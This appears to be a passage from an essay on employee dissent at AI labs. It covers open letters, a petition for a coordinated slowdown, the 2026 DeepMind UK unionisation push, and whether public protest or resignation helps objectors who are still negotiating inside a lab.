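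The signatories understood the problem of the ten researchers, and their letter partly solved it by showing each person how many others agreed. But they didn't promise to act if their leaders ignored them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the night Anthropic's deadline passed, and Google followed in April. The letter didn't keep the companies united, though it may have contributed to OpenAI's later promise to renegotiate parts of its deal.

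"Pacing the Frontier", the petition for a coordinated slowdown, asked less of the companies and more of the government. Chief executives supported it too, so employees could sign without fearing for their jobs, but signing gave them little leverage over their employers. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. But the pause followed the Hugging Face breach, so it is weak evidence that the petition worked. By September the United States still had no federal law regulating AI models.

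The petition could still help someone inside a lab. If Lena's chief executive has signed it, she can ask him why the lab won't take one day to check each experiment when he has called for the whole world to slow down. He could answer that slowing down is safe only if rivals do too, but that answer is weaker when the checks would barely affect the lab's position in the race.

### The union at DeepMind

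A union can turn support into action more reliably than a letter can. A strike ballot works rather like a conditional pledge, since members vote in private and nobody has to walk out unless enough vote yes. In May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that they wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools. The CWU said unprecedented numbers of DeepMind employees had joined in the preceding months.

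By 20 May the staff had won talks about recognition but none of these demands. Their 98 per cent vote for recognition doesn't show what the rest of DeepMind's staff wanted, because only CWU members took part.

British law may also limit what the union can achieve. The Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, can order an unwilling employer to recognise a union, but the employer then has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to more. A strike mainly about which customers Google serves might lose the legal protection that covers disputes over working conditions. The demand for an individual right to refuse work is probably in a stronger legal position, because it concerns what an employee has to do. Such a right would also help employees who never join a strike.

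### Whether public action helps the people still inside

Public protest can make an internal objector look more reasonable. If outsiders are demanding a ban on advanced AI, an employee's request for human review of every training run sounds modest. In two online experiments on animal rights and climate activism, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. The participants were members of the public, though, and an executive activists have just attacked may be less receptive to a moderate objector.

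Publicity also shows people inside a company that their colleagues agree with them. After Coxon's posts, other Anthropic researchers publicly called his account broadly accurate, and two OpenAI safety staff wrote that the labs should slow down. They could have said so earlier, but joining a public argument is easier than starting one. The next person at either company who raises the subject will already know some of the colleagues who agree.

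But managers may respond by restricting internal discussion, as Google did after Maven. Public dissent can also weaken a company's negotiating position with the government. Curi reported that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Objectors may welcome that effect if they oppose the deal, but regret it if the company is negotiating for limits they want.

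Whether a public resignation helps the people still negotiating inside the lab depends largely on what they want and how close they are to getting it. If the director has ignored Lena's memo for three months, a colleague who resigns publicly could finally make him read it. But if he is about to approve human review, the resignation could bring in lawyers who tell him to put nothing more in writing. The colleague may have good reasons to go public either way, but he could ask Lena how her talks are going before choosing the day.
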